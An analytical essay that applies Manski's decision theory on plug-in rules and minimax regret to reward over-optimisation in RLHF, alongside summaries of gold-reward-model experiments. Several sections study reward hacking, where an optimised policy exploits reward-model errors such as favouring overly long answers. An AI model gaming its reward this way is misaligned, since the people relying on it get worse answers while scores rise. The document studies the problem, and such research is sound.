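# As-if optimisation of a learned reward model: does judging plug-in policies across all feasible states explain reward over-optimisation?

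## Learned rewards and decisions under an unknown state

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. Developers collect the judgements, fit a second model that predicts them, and train the language model to earn high predicted scores. The predicted score only approximates what people value, so training hard against it can lead to over-optimisation, where the score keeps rising while the answers stop improving or get worse.

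Economists have a similar worry about the much older practice of estimating an unknown quantity and then acting as if the estimate were exact. The econometrician Charles Manski argues that people who do this should judge the practice by how it performs in every situation they think possible, including those in which their model is wrong. Over-optimisation looks like an obvious case for his argument, but judging how well it fits requires some terms from economics and machine learning.

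### Fitting a reward to comparisons

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) divides RLHF into three steps. Developers train a language model to follow instructions, then collect human preferences and fit a reward model to them, and finally optimise the language model against the reward model's scores. RLHF is now one part of a longer process, post-training, which also includes reinforcement learning on tasks where a program can check the result, such as a maths answer or a piece of code. RLHF covers qualities that no program can check, such as tone and helpfulness.

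The judgements usually come as comparisons. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians that shares Lambert's title, point out that people often find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one. To turn the choices into numbers, developers commonly assume the Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Each response y to a prompt x has a hidden reward r(x, y), and the chance that a rater prefers y to a rival y′ depends only on the gap d = r(x, y) − r(x, y′):

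P(y preferred to y′) = 1 / (1 + exp(−d))

If the gap between two answers' rewards is zero, a rater is equally likely to prefer either. Suppose 100 raters compare the same two answers and 80 prefer the first. The maximum-likelihood estimate of the gap, the value that makes this result most likely, is ln(80/20), or about 1.39. If a different 100 raters had split 70 to 30, the estimate would have been 0.85. The data determine only the gap, so rewards of 1.39 and 0 fit exactly as well as rewards of 11.39 and 10.

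In practice, nobody collects a hundred votes on every pair, and almost all possible responses get none. Developers therefore take a pretrained language model, replace its final layer with one that outputs a single number, and fit the model to all the comparisons at once. The resulting learned reward scores any response, including kinds that no rater has seen. Optimisation depends on these extrapolated scores, but errors in them can lead to over-optimisation.

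### Optimising against the score

A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each response to each prompt, and a language model amounts to one. Optimisation starts from a reference policy, typically the model as it stood after instruction training, and shifts probability towards responses with a high learned reward. Developers commonly charge the policy for moving away from its starting point. If r̂ is the learned reward, π the policy and π₀ the reference policy, they maximise

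(average of r̂ under π) − τ × KL(π ‖ π₀)

where the KL divergence measures how far π has moved from π₀, and τ sets the price of moving. The best policy under this objective, as Liu and colleagues show, has probabilities proportional to π₀(y | x) × exp(r̂(x, y)/τ).

If the reference policy gives each of the two answers in the example a probability of one half, the optimised policy gives the first answer 80% at τ = 1 and 94% at τ = 0.5. As τ falls towards zero, this probability approaches 100%, and the preference of the 20 raters out of 100 who chose the other answer no longer affects the output.

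Nobody can evaluate that formula over every possible response, so developers approximate it with algorithms such as proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which sample responses, score them and adjust the model in small steps. Best-of-N needs no further training. The developer draws N responses from the reference policy and returns the one with the highest learned reward. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) uses the conventional formula for how far this moves the policy, log N − (N − 1)/N, which gives 1.8 for N = 16 and 8.0 for N = 8,192.

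Over-optimisation is visible in a plot of reward against distance from the reference policy. At first the learned reward and the true reward, which it is meant to estimate, rise together. Then the learned reward keeps rising while the true reward levels off and often falls. Experimenters can plot the true reward because they use a stronger reward model, the gold reward, in its place. The point where the curves diverge depends on the amount of data. Aouad and colleagues analyse an idealised case in which responses have independent, normally distributed rewards. There, the gain from M comparisons and a KL divergence of K grows at most like the square root of K or of log M, whichever is smaller. Ten times as many comparisons raise log M by only 2.3. This upper bound can explain why the true reward levels off, but not why it falls.

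### Wald's framework

The statistician Abraham Wald developed his theory of decisions between 1939 and 1950, and Manski (2019) restates it for economists in *Econometrics for Decision Making*. A decision maker picks an action c, and the resulting welfare, w(c, s), depends on the state of nature s, which is one complete possibility for the unknown facts that matter. The decision maker doesn't know the true state but can list all the states that seem feasible, called the state space. Manski (2026) gives an example in *Systemic Methodological Dysfunction in Statistical Research for Clinical Decisions* of a doctor who must either keep a patient under surveillance or treat aggressively. Each state is a pair of probabilities of illness, one for each choice.

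Here is an invented case with two actions and three states, where a higher number means more welfare.

| Action | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | Lowest welfare | Average welfare | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the reference policy | 4 | 5 | 3 | 3 | 4.00 | 5 |
| Use the optimised policy | 9 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 3.67 | 3 |

One action dominates another if it does at least as well in every state and better in at least one. Nearly everyone agrees that a decision maker should discard dominated actions. Neither action here dominates the other, so choosing between them requires a further criterion.

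Under the Bayesian criterion, the decision maker puts a probability on each state and picks the action with the higher average. With equal probabilities, that means keeping the reference policy. But the choice is sensitive to the probabilities. If State 1 gets a probability above three eighths, with the rest split evenly, the optimised policy has the higher average. Manski finds this criterion compelling when the decision maker has credible probabilities, but notes that its advocates have long struggled to say where those come from.

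Wald also studied maximin, which needs no probabilities and picks the action whose worst case is least bad. Maximin keeps the reference policy because a worst case of 3 is better than a worst case of 0.

Minimax regret, which Leonard Savage proposed in 1951, selects the action whose maximum regret across states is smallest. An action's regret in a given state is the welfare of the best available action in that state minus its own welfare. The reference policy has a maximum regret of 5, in State 1, and the optimised policy has a maximum regret of 3, in States 2 and 3, so minimax regret selects the optimised policy. Randomising between them can reduce the maximum expected regret further. A decision maker who uses the optimised policy with probability 5/8, and otherwise keeps the reference policy, has an expected regret of 1.875 in every state.

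Manski mostly uses minimax regret, partly because of how it handles medical trials. When doctors have trial results on two treatments, maximin ignores the results, whereas minimax regret comes very close to picking the treatment with the better average outcome in the trial. Picking that treatment means acting as if an estimate were exact, so as-if optimisation isn't always bad, and any criticism of it has to be specific to the problem. Herman Chernoff objected in 1954 that removing an option nobody was going to choose can change which of the other options minimax regret selects. Manski replies that what matters is the effect on welfare, and that this oddity need not lead anyone to a dominated choice.

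So far the decision maker has had no data. Wald's central idea was the statistical decision function, a rule fixed in advance that maps every possible data set to an action. Because the data vary by chance, the action does too, so Wald scored a rule in each state by its expected welfare across samples. Suppose a rule picks the worse action in the table 10% of the time in State 1, 30% in State 2 and 20% in State 3. Multiplying these error rates by the losses gives expected regrets of 0.5, 0.9 and 0.6. The rule's maximum regret is therefore 0.9, much lower than that of either action chosen without data. Someone whose model left out State 2 would calculate a maximum regret of 0.6, which is the kind of mistake Manski's argument about estimates addresses.

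The data ordinarily don't rule out State 2, even if it is false. Manski (2022), in *Identification and Statistical Decision Theory*, stresses that a finite sample can make a state look unlikely without ruling it out, so the state space doesn't change when the data arrive. He distinguishes this from a worse problem, partial identification, in which even unlimited data of the available kind would leave several states possible. More comparisons make estimates from small samples more reliable, but only stronger assumptions or a different kind of data will help with partial identification.

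### Rewards as states, policies as actions

In RLHF, the data are the comparisons, and a state is one possible true reward function, which assigns a reward to every response. The action is a policy, and its welfare is the average true reward of the responses it produces. The reward model is the estimate of the state. The procedure that turns the raters' choices into a policy is a statistical decision function. Wald's assumption that the state determines the probability of each possible data set also holds, because the Bradley–Terry formula converts a true reward function into the probability of every label.

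As-if optimisation, or a plug-in rule, is Manski's term for estimating the state and then choosing what would be best if the estimate were exact. Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026) describe RLHF in nearly the same words in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They write that developers estimate the learned reward from limited comparisons and that it is "then optimized as if it were the objective". They also note that the developer must commit to one policy before learning which reward function is true. Wald's decision maker is in the same position.

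Liu and colleagues treat reward hacking, in which a policy exploits the mistakes of its reward model, in general terms as a problem of decision making under model misspecification. A reward model can be accurate on average over the comparisons that raters made and still lead to a bad policy, because the optimiser looks for the responses with the highest scores, and some of those scores are high by mistake. Wang and colleagues add that the error depends on the decision, because as the policy shifts, it produces responses further from those the raters saw. In Wald's terms, the true reward function stays fixed while the policy's welfare comes to depend on a different part of it.

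The translation isn't perfect. Ordinary RLHF is a plug-in rule with an added penalty for leaving the reference policy, and someone who really believed the reward estimate would have no reason to accept that penalty unless they valued staying close for its own sake. We also have to specify whose reward counts as the true one, because raters disagree. Wang and colleagues average over the population of users, while Liu and colleagues leave open whether the target should be the average person, a subgroup or each individual.

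A less obvious problem with maximin is that its choice can depend on constants that the preference data cannot determine. Comparing answers to the same prompt reveals only differences in reward, so no number of comparisons can distinguish a reward function from the same function with a constant added. Adding a different constant in each state leaves regret unchanged but can change worst-case welfare. If we shift each column of the table so that the better action scores zero, the reference policy has welfare −5, 0 and 0, and the optimised policy has 0, −3 and −3. Maximin then switches to the optimised policy, in agreement with minimax regret. A developer who wants to use maximin therefore has to fix the constants by some other means.

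### Risk and the falling curve

Manski's argument raises two questions. Does evaluating a plug-in policy across the whole state space show that the policy is risky? Does it also explain why the true reward falls in practice?

Showing that plug-in policies are risky wouldn't settle whether that risk explains over-optimisation. Manski is explicit that Wald's theory prescribes how people ought to choose and does not predict what will happen when they choose badly. A policy can be shown to be risky by finding one feasible reward function under which its regret is large, even if that function is not the true one. The falling curve is observed for a particular policy under a particular true reward function. Regret also compares a policy with the best one available, while over-optimisation compares it with an earlier point in its own optimisation. In State 1 of the table, the developer who keeps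 the reference policy has a regret of 5 but has not over-optimised.

A plug-in rule can have large regret in some states without causing over-optimisation on average, as a detail in the proofs of Aouad and colleagues shows. They consider a learned reward that equals, for each response, the average true reward given the data, under the correct probabilities over states. Any policy chosen from the data then has an expected true reward equal to its expected learned reward. Optimising this learned reward is a plug-in rule, and averaged over states and data sets, the true reward cannot fall while the learned reward rises. Developers' reward models lack this guarantee because they are neural networks fitted by maximum likelihood and nobody knows the correct probabilities. Anyone explaining over-optimisation has to identify what is wrong with the scores these models give and why optimisation selects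 for those errors.

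## A sentencing decision in Utah and Manski's argument about plug-in rules

Manski illustrates his argument with a decision about juvenile offenders in Utah. Judges there have had discretion over whether to sentence a young offender to residential confinement. In 1998 Manski and the criminologist Daniel Nagin compared two rules that could replace this discretion, one confining every offender and the other confining none. They had records on all male offenders in the state who were born from 1970 through 1974 and convicted before age 16. They counted a sentence as a success if the boy committed no new offence in the next two years.

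| Sentence | Share of offenders | Share of this group who did not reoffend |
|---|---|---|
| Confinement | 11% | 23% |
| No confinement | 89% | 41% |

A judge using a plug-in rule would treat 23% and 41% as the success rates that the two sentences would have for everybody, and so would confine nobody. But the records don't show how the confined boys would have behaved if judges had released them, or how the released boys would have behaved in confinement. Judges may have confined the boys who seemed most likely to reoffend, in which case the 23% reflects which boys were confined as well as the effect of confinement.

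### From estimate to action

In Manski's argument, published in *Econometrica* in 2021, a model replaces the state space S with a model space, S_m, and anyone who uses the model acts as if S_m listed every possibility. In Utah, a state is a pair of unknown numbers, the success rate that the released boys would have had in confinement and the success rate that the confined boys would have had without it. If the planner assumes nothing about them, S contains every pair of numbers between 0 and 1. The plug-in rule relies on a model in which judges sentenced as if at random, and that model allows only the pair 0.23 and 0.41.

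That model might be true, because its one state also belongs to S. Other models have no state in common with S. Manski uses such models to formalise the statistician George Box's remark that "All models are wrong, but some are useful". He reads Box as referring to simplifications that nobody believes could be literally correct. Manski adds that a model is useful for a particular decision if the rule built on it gives acceptably high welfare across S, relative to what is possible, so the same model can be useful for one decision and not for another.

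The model space of a reward model contains the reward functions its network can represent, together with the Bradley–Terry assumption about how raters choose. Box's remark may well apply to this space. For example, if raters disagree about what makes a good answer, their pooled choices may not fit the Bradley–Terry formula under any single reward function.

The plug-in rule first uses an estimator to turn the data ψ into a single state, s(ψ), in the model space S_m. The decision maker then picks the action c that maximises w(c, s(ψ)), the welfare c would produce if s(ψ) were the true state. Neither step uses any state outside S_m.

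People use plug-in rules partly because finding the best action for one state takes much less computation than comparing every possible decision function in every state. They also cite consistency theorems, which show that the estimate converges on the true state as the sample grows. Manski replies that these theorems assume a correct model and describe a limit that no actual sample reaches, so they can give reason to expect a plug-in rule to perform well but can't prove that it does. Establishing that requires computing the rule's expected welfare at the actual sample size in each state in S. He calls this idea obvious in retrospect, though few people had appreciated it.

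More data won't correct a wrong model. Manski cites Halbert White's 1982 result that, when a model is wrong, the maximum-likelihood estimate converges on the member of the model space that is closest, in a particular statistical sense, to the process that generated the data. Developers usually fit reward models by maximum likelihood, so with enough comparisons the fitted model should approach the reward function that best predicts raters' choices on the kinds of comparison in the data. That function may be a poor guide to responses that rarely appear in the data.

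The economist Trygve Haavelmo, whose 1944 thesis based econometrics on probability theory, wrote that the "seemingly logical 'two-step' procedure" of estimating a distribution and then deriving predictions from the estimate "may not be very efficient". He suggested following Wald instead, by discarding dominated rules and choosing the remaining rule with the smallest worst-case expected loss. But he warned that this would involve "heavy algebra", and then sketched an example that used the two-step procedure.

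Econometricians mostly kept estimation and decision-making as two separate steps. In 1953 Tjalling Koopmans and William Hood defended this practice by describing estimates as "raw materials" that researchers can produce without a particular decision in mind and that can be used to solve many different problems. Reward models are similarly attractive because a developer can train one and then use it for best-of-N, for PPO or for comparing finished models.

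### Regret in Utah

The Utah records bound the success rate under each mandate. If the state confines everyone, the boys whom judges confined contribute 0.11 × 0.23 = 0.025 to the overall success rate. The other 89% might all reoffend or all stay out of trouble, so the overall rate could be anywhere from 0.025 to 0.915. If the state confines no one, the boys whom judges released contribute 0.89 × 0.41 = 0.365, and the remaining 11% can add at most 0.11, so the rate could be anywhere from 0.365 to 0.475.

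| Mandate | Lowest success rate | Highest success rate | Maximum regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confine everyone | 0.025 | 0.915 | 0.475 − 0.025 = 0.45 |
| Confine no one | 0.365 | 0.475 | 0.915 − 0.365 = 0.55 |

Each mandate has its largest regret in the state where it does worst and the alternative does best. The plug-in rule leads to confining no one, which is the mandate with the larger maximum regret. Someone who looked only at the model space would calculate a regret of zero for that choice.

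If the state can treat similar offenders differently, it can do better than either mandate by releasing a random 45% and confining the rest. In the worst state for confinement, 55% of the boys get a sentence that is worse by 0.45. In the worst state for release, 45% get a sentence that is worse by 0.55. The regret is about 0.25 in both cases. Manski (2025), in *Econometrics for Credible Policy Choice under Uncertainty*, compares this kind of split to an investor's diversification, because it prevents the gross error of giving everybody the inferior treatment. Laws or norms that require equal treatment may rule out such a split.

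One could object that the worst state for release is hard to believe. In that state, every boy whom judges released would have stayed out of trouble if confined, although only 23% of the boys they did confine managed it. Elsewhere in the same article, Manski runs simulations in which observed and missing success rates can differ by at most 0.5. Applying that limit to Utah reverses the ranking. The missing success rate under confinement can then be no higher than 0.73, and the maximum regret is 0.31 for confining no one and 0.44 for confining everyone. If we restrict only the missing success rate under confinement, minimax regret favours mandatory confinement only when that rate could be above about 0.887. (Maximin favours confining no one even without a restriction, because a worst case of 0.365 is better than one of 0.025.)

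So the example doesn't show that Utah should confine young offenders, and the plug-in choice may well be right. I think Manski's criticism still holds, because a planner who relies on the 0.5 limit has stated an assumption that others can dispute, while one who uses the plug-in rule makes a far stronger assumption without comparing it with any alternative. Manski's "Law of Decreasing Credibility" holds that stronger assumptions make a conclusion less credible.

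### Missing outcomes and small samples

The Utah records cover the whole group, so there is no sampling error, and all the uncertainty in the example comes from partial identification. Manski traces the distinction between the two to Koopmans, who introduced the term "identification" in 1949.

A simple prediction problem shows how large each part can be. Suppose we want to predict the average of some outcome between 0 and 1 in a population, and part of the population never reports it. The midpoint predictor uses the average of the K observed outcomes for the people who report, and one half for everyone else. Regret here is the mean squared error in estimating the population average. Dominitz and Manski showed in 2017 that the predictor's maximum regret, when the reporting rate is known, is

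¼ × [P(observed)²/K + P(missing)²]

With 100 observed outcomes (K = 100) and outcomes missing for 20% of the population, maximum regret is 0.0116. Sampling error contributes 0.0016, which shrinks as K grows. The missing outcomes contribute the other 0.01, which remains as long as a fifth of the population doesn't report. Raising K from 100 to a million would therefore reduce maximum regret by only about 14%.

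A plug-in rule for the same problem predicts the average of the observed outcomes, as if the missing outcomes were similar to them. Manski simulated both methods for yes-or-no outcomes and samples of 100 people, including those who don't report.

| Share missing | Limit on the gap between observed and missing rates | Midpoint predictor | Plug-in rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | None | 0.012 | 0.039 |
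| 20% | 0.5 | 0.012 | 0.013 |
| 90% | None | 0.195 | 0.778 |
| 90% | 0.5 | 0.195 | 0.228 |

The plug-in rule does almost as well as the midpoint predictor when the missing outcomes can't differ too much from the observed ones. Without that limit, its maximum regret is three to four times the midpoint predictor's, and a bigger sample barely helps. With 20% of outcomes missing, the plug-in rule's maximum regret is 0.039 whether the sample has 25 people or 100.

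### Plug-in predictions from a wrong model

In December 2025 Jeff Dominitz and Manski posted *Limit Regret in Binary Treatment Choice with Misspecified Plug-In Predictors and Decision Thresholds*, which they have since revised and renamed *Regret in Treatment Choice when Welfare Varies with an Uncertain Event* (Dominitz and Manski 2025). They study a clinician's choice between surveillance and aggressive treatment. Surveillance gives welfare of 1 if the patient is healthy and 0 if the patient is ill. Treatment gives U in both cases. The clinician should therefore treat when the probability of illness is above 1 − U.

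The clinician doesn't know this probability, so she plugs in an estimate. An error does no harm if the estimate is on the same side of the threshold as the true probability. If the estimate falls on the other side, the loss is the distance from the true probability to the threshold. Expected regret is this distance multiplied by the chance of choosing wrongly. A large error can therefore do less harm than a small one. In *Probabilistic Prediction for Binary Treatment Choice*, Manski (2021) finds that accuracy in test samples is an unsatisfactory way to judge predictions meant to guide decisions.

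With a correct model, the right thresholds and unlimited data, maximum regret is zero for every value of U. This supports the division of labour that Koopmans and Hood defended, in which one team estimates the probabilities and another decides what to do with them. If the model is wrong, dividing the work this way can reduce welfare, because the best threshold may depend on the model's errors.

To measure the loss, Dominitz and Manski simulated four equally large groups of patients, numbered 0 to 3. Each state was a combination of illness probabilities for the four groups. Each group had 21 possible probabilities, so there were 194,481 states. The table gives maximum regret when U is 0.5 and the clinician treats if the estimate exceeds 0.5.

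| Prediction method | 40 patients | Unlimited data |
|---|---|---|
| Separate rate for each group (correct model) | 0.04 | 0.00 |
| Classifier that predicts only "ill" or "healthy" | 0.14 | 0.13 |
| One rate for all patients | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Logit curve across the groups | 0.25 | 0.31 |
| Straight line across the groups | 0.25 | 0.34 |

All of these improve on having no data, where maximum regret is 0.50. But the logit and linear models get worse as the data become unlimited, because in some states their long-run estimates lie on the wrong side of the threshold. In a small sample, chance variation sometimes moves the estimate to the right side. Unlimited data remove that variation, so the mistake becomes certain. The consistency theorems don't cover this case because they assume the model is correct.

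Using a wrong model can also be worse than having no data. When the value of treatment ranged from 0.1 to 0.9 across the four groups, a clinician with no data had a maximum regret of 0.20. With unlimited data and a threshold suited to each group, the logit model had a maximum regret of 0.23. The classifier, whose choices don't depend on the threshold, had a maximum regret of 0.31.

As in Utah, a smaller state space changes the results. When U is 0.5, requiring that illness either stay level or become more likely from each group to the next lowers maximum regret from 0.34 to 0.08 for the linear model and from 0.31 to 0.05 for the logit model. The models and their estimates are unchanged, but they do better because the restriction removes the states in which a line or a logit curve is most misleading.

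Dominitz and Manski also analyse a model that extrapolates to groups with no data. Suppose its predictions are exactly right for every observed group and the state space allows any illness probability in the others. If U is 0.5, maximum regret is half the share of patients in the unobserved groups, or 0.10 if that share is 20%. No model or threshold can lower this maximum, because every choice for an unobserved group is wrong in some feasible state.

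### Responses that nobody has rated

A reward model extrapolates much further than this, because raters judge only a tiny share of the responses that a language model could give. The nearest example in Manski's work is a May 2024 election poll, which Dominitz and Manski (2025) discuss in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*. The poll's response rate was below 1.4%, and 54.4% of respondents supported Donald Trump. If we assume nothing about the people who didn't respond, his support could have been anywhere from 0.7% to 99.4%. Pollsters get a single figure by assuming that respondents resemble non-respondents with similar characteristics. Dominitz and Manski say that machine-learning researchers generally handle missing data in much the same way.

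Many reward functions fit the raters' choices about equally well but score unrated responses differently, and training returns one of them. In *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, Manski (2026) criticises researchers for likewise settling on one hypothesis when several fit the data, often by picking the simplest and appealing to Occam's razor. He knows of no serious reason to think that simpler hypotheses are more likely to be true, and he asks whether choosing them leads to good decisions. He would rather consider every hypothesis that remains credible when making the decision.

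We do know something about the responses that a reward model's raters haven't rated. If raters like one clear answer, they will probably like a close paraphrase of it, and a state space built without this information is too large. (Dominitz and Manski use the word "nihilist" for a decision maker who disregards credible information.) It is harder to say how far the true reward can depart from the learned reward as responses become less like the rated ones. A developer has to decide this to compute maximum regret, just as the planner in Utah has to decide how well the released boys might have done in confinement.

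Unlike in Utah, where nobody can observe how a released boy would have behaved in confinement, a developer can pay raters to judge any response. The unrated responses are also strictly a problem of sampling error if the rated ones come from a reference policy that gives every response some probability. Unlimited comparisons would then eventually include every response and, if the Bradley–Terry model is correct, determine every difference in reward. In practice, a response with a probability of one in a trillion won't turn up in a hundred thousand comparisons, so its reward is about as uncertain as a missing outcome in Utah. Partial identification in the strict sense arises when extra ratings wouldn't help, for example if raters consistently prefer a confident wrong answer to a hesitant right one.

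The other difference is that optimisation changes how much the missing data matter. Dominitz and Manski's clinician takes the mix of patients as given, so the share in unobserved groups is fixed. But optimisation moves a policy away from the responses that raters saw, as Wang and colleagues point out. The same reward model could therefore lead to a small maximum regret after light optimisation and a large one after heavy optimisation.

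### When the plug-in rule does well

Plug-in rules work best with data from randomised trials. These trials assign treatments at random, so patients on one treatment should resemble those on the other, apart from sampling error. The assumption that was unconvincing in Utah therefore holds by design. The obvious plug-in rule, which economists call the empirical success rule, picks the treatment with the better average result. Jörg Stoye showed in 2009 that with two treatments, a balanced design and a moderate sample, this rule minimises maximum regret exactly or approximately. Manski and Aleksey Tetenov found that it also comes much closer to the best possible choice than the usual practice of adopting a new treatment only if its advantage is statistically significant.

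A plug-in rule can make the right choice even when its assumption has no support. If Utah's judges had confined half of the offenders, with the same success rates of 23% and 41%, the maximum regret would have been 0.41 for confining no one and 0.59 for confining everyone, so both the plug-in rule and minimax regret would have chosen to confine no one. Manski shows that with an even split the plug-in rule always chooses the same mandate as minimax regret, even if the planner knows nothing about the missing outcomes. The plug-in rule makes the wrong choice in Utah because 89% of the outcomes under confinement are missing, compared with 11% without it, and the rule does not account for this difference.

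Stoye also found a case in which even a perfect trial doesn't help. Suppose doctors record something about each patient that varies continuously, such as a blood measurement, and the state space puts no limit on how the effect of treatment varies with it. The minimax-regret rule then makes no use of the trial results, because no two patients have exactly the same measurement and nothing in the state space connects one patient's response to another's. Similarly, most prompts to a language model never recur word for word, so a developer can learn from comparisons only by assuming that similar prompts and responses should receive similar rewards. Since every useful rule relies on assumptions, relying on them can't be the objection to plug-in rules. Manski demands that people check how a rule performs when its assumptions fail in ways they consider feasible.

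### Advice and prediction

Manski stresses that Wald's theory is prescriptive, so the maximum regret of 0.55 in Utah is not a forecast. If judges did sentence as if at random, releasing everyone would have been the better mandate, with zero regret. Predicting a loss of 0.55 would require evidence that the true state resembles the worst one, which the maximum-regret calculation does not provide.

Manski's examples come from medicine, sentencing and polling, and he has not predicted that optimising a learned reward will lower the true reward. His paper with Dominitz on superintelligence is about missing data in surveys and treatment studies. Later authors, including Wang and colleagues, analyse RLHF as a decision of this kind. The comparison between Utah's missing outcomes and unrated responses extends Manski's argument beyond what he has claimed.

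## Experiments in which a second reward model plays the truth

Plotting true reward against distance from the reference policy would take many human judgements at every point on the curve. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) instead replaced the human raters with a "gold" reward model. It had 6 billion parameters and came from InstructGPT, an early instruction-following system from OpenAI.

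A language model wrote pairs of responses to the same prompts, and the response with the higher gold score counted as preferred. This gave 100,000 comparisons. Smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, were trained on 90,000 of them, and the rest were kept for validation. A 1.2-billion-parameter policy was then optimised against each learned reward, using best-of-N or PPO, and the gold model scored the resulting responses.

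The comparisons contain no rater noise, since the response with the higher gold score was always labelled as preferred. A learned reward can still be wrong because the comparisons cover few responses, because its network is too small to reproduce the gold model, or because training finds a poor fit.

### The shape of the fall

With both methods, the gold reward rose and then fell while the learned reward kept rising. Gao and colleagues fitted the curves in terms of d, the square root of the KL divergence. If R is the gain in gold reward over the reference policy, measured in standard deviations of the gold score, then

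best-of-N: R = d × (α − β × d)

PPO: R = d × (α − β × log d)

A larger α means a larger gain, and a larger β means an earlier and steeper fall. The best-of-N curve peaks at d = α/2β, where the gain is α²/4β. (One of the paper's captions gives α/2β as the height of the peak, but that is the distance at which it occurs.)

The paper plots its fitted values of α and β but does not list them, so the table uses invented values, α = 1 and β = 0.25. The two largest values of N come from the paper.

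| N | KL divergence | d | Gain in gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1.8 | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| 147 | 4.0 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

A developer who draws 60,000 responses instead of 147 loses a third of the gain. The developer can't see the loss in the learned reward, because the highest of 60,000 scores is at least as high as the highest of the first 147.

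Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula using data up to N = 1,000, then ran the experiment up to N = 60,000 and found that the formula predicted the new results well. The PPO formula can't be right very close to the reference policy, where its slope is infinite, but the alternatives they tried fitted or extrapolated worse.

PPO reaches the same gold reward as best-of-N only at a much larger KL divergence, and it starts to over-optimise at a larger divergence too. KL divergence is therefore a poor way to compare how hard two methods have optimised. When gold reward is plotted against the learned reward instead, the two curves look more alike, though PPO reaches a higher peak.

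The fall also occurs without a separate reward model. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found a similar rise and fall in methods that train a policy directly on comparisons.

### Larger reward models, more data and a KL penalty

With 90,000 comparisons, larger reward models led to higher peaks in gold reward. For PPO, a single value of α fitted reward models of every size, so the improvement came entirely from a lower β. Small changes in β can move the PPO curve's peak a long way, because it occurs at d = exp(α/β − 1). With invented numbers, if α is 1, reducing β from 0.5 to 0.4 moves the peak from a KL divergence of 7.4 to one of 20 and raises the gain at the peak from 1.36 to 1.79. A larger network can represent more reward functions, so in Manski's terms these runs enlarge the model space while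 the true state stays the same.

Making the policy larger had less effect on over-optimisation. A policy with 6 billion parameters started from a higher gold reward and gained less, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

Once there were about 2,000 comparisons, adding more raised the gold reward and reduced over-optimisation. With fewer, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Training four times on the same 2,000 comparisons left the gold reward unchanged, whereas using 8,000 different comparisons raised it substantially. In Dominitz and Manski's simulations, unlimited data made some wrong models worse. The two results are compatible because Dominitz and Manski looked for the worst of many states, while Gao and colleagues observed only one.

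Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for the effect of data. Aouad and colleagues supplied one in 2026, using a gold model with 70 billion parameters and reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion. They trained on M comparisons, with M ranging from 600 to 300,000, and recorded the highest gold reward that best-of-N reached at any N up to 8,192. For the smallest reward model, a straight line in the square root of log M explained 99.2% of the variation in this peak, while a straight line in M explained 57.1%. (A straight line in log M did almost as well, at 99.0%.)

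This rate of improvement is discouraging. Going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises the square root of log M from 2.53 to 3.55, and the same increase again would take about 1.2 billion comparisons, if the linear trend continues that far. The pattern also held when Aouad and colleagues drew noisy labels from the Bradley–Terry model, which changed about a third of the labels. They selected or reweighted responses from the reference policy without training a new policy, so their formula may not apply to PPO.

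Gao and colleagues also varied the KL penalty in PPO training. A higher penalty made the policy settle closer to the reference policy. But at any given KL divergence, the gold reward was about the same with or without the penalty, so the penalty acted like early stopping. The penalty also raised the learned reward at a given divergence, which widened the gap between the learned and gold rewards. They therefore set the penalty to zero in their other PPO runs, so those runs are closer to a pure plug-in rule than ordinary RLHF is.

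They warn that this result may be sensitive to training settings. If it holds more widely, a penalty prevents over-optimisation only when the developer chooses one that stops the policy near its peak true reward, and finding that peak requires some measure of the true reward.

### Do unrated responses cause the fall?

Random error alone needn't make the gold reward fall. Suppose the learned reward equals the gold reward plus independent, normally distributed noise. Optimisation then selects partly for noise, but the gold reward still rises. If the gold reward and the noise have equal variance, the gold reward rises half as fast as the learned reward. A fall requires a different kind of error, such as one with heavy tails or one that grows as the policy moves away from the rated responses.

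Gao and colleagues expected the fall to come mainly from the movement of the policy. In their example, if longer answers are better throughout the rated responses, a reward model may extrapolate that longer is always better, and an optimised policy will then write answers that are longer than is useful. The researchers had seen policies do this in other experiments, but they did not isolate the cause of the fall in this one.

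*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) comes closer to a test. It starts from a reward model that can't represent the true reward exactly. As White's result implies, more comparisons from the reference policy improve the fit only to that policy's responses, and the optimised policy responds differently.

The remedy is to reweight the existing comparisons, retrain the reward model on them, optimise the policy further and repeat. Each comparison's weight is the joint probability of its two responses under the current policy, divided by their joint probability under the reference policy. If each response has become three times as likely, the comparison counts nine times as much.

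They first tried this on a toy problem in which an action is a point in a square and the reward model is a tiny neural network. With ordinary training, the true reward rose and then fell as the reward model became less accurate on the policy's current actions. With reweighting, the policy came close to the best possible one in three rounds. At least in this case, the reward model's poor fit to the policy's new actions seems to explain the fall, because correcting the fit prevented the fall without any new labels.

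The evidence from language models is harder to interpret. Ackermann and colleagues trained a 1-billion-parameter model to summarise Reddit posts and scored its summaries with an 8-billion-parameter gold model. The win rate is the share of posts for which the gold model scored the policy's summary above a reference summary. Each figure comes from a single run.

| Training method | Win rate |
|---|---|
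| Ordinary PPO | 59.6% |
| PPO with the KL penalty measured from a more recent policy | 67.5% |
| Full method, two rounds | 68.6% |
| Full method, three rounds | 71.7% |

The full method also measures its KL penalty from a more recent policy, and this change alone, with the original reward model, produces 7.9 of the 12.1 percentage points gained. The change lets the policy move further from the original reference policy. If ordinary PPO had already passed its peak, moving further under the same learned reward should have lowered the gold reward, so the penalty was probably limiting PPO's improvement. Reducing the penalty in ordinary PPO also helped, though it never matched the full method. The gold reward levelled off under ordinary PPO, so these experiments provide little evidence about what makes it fall.

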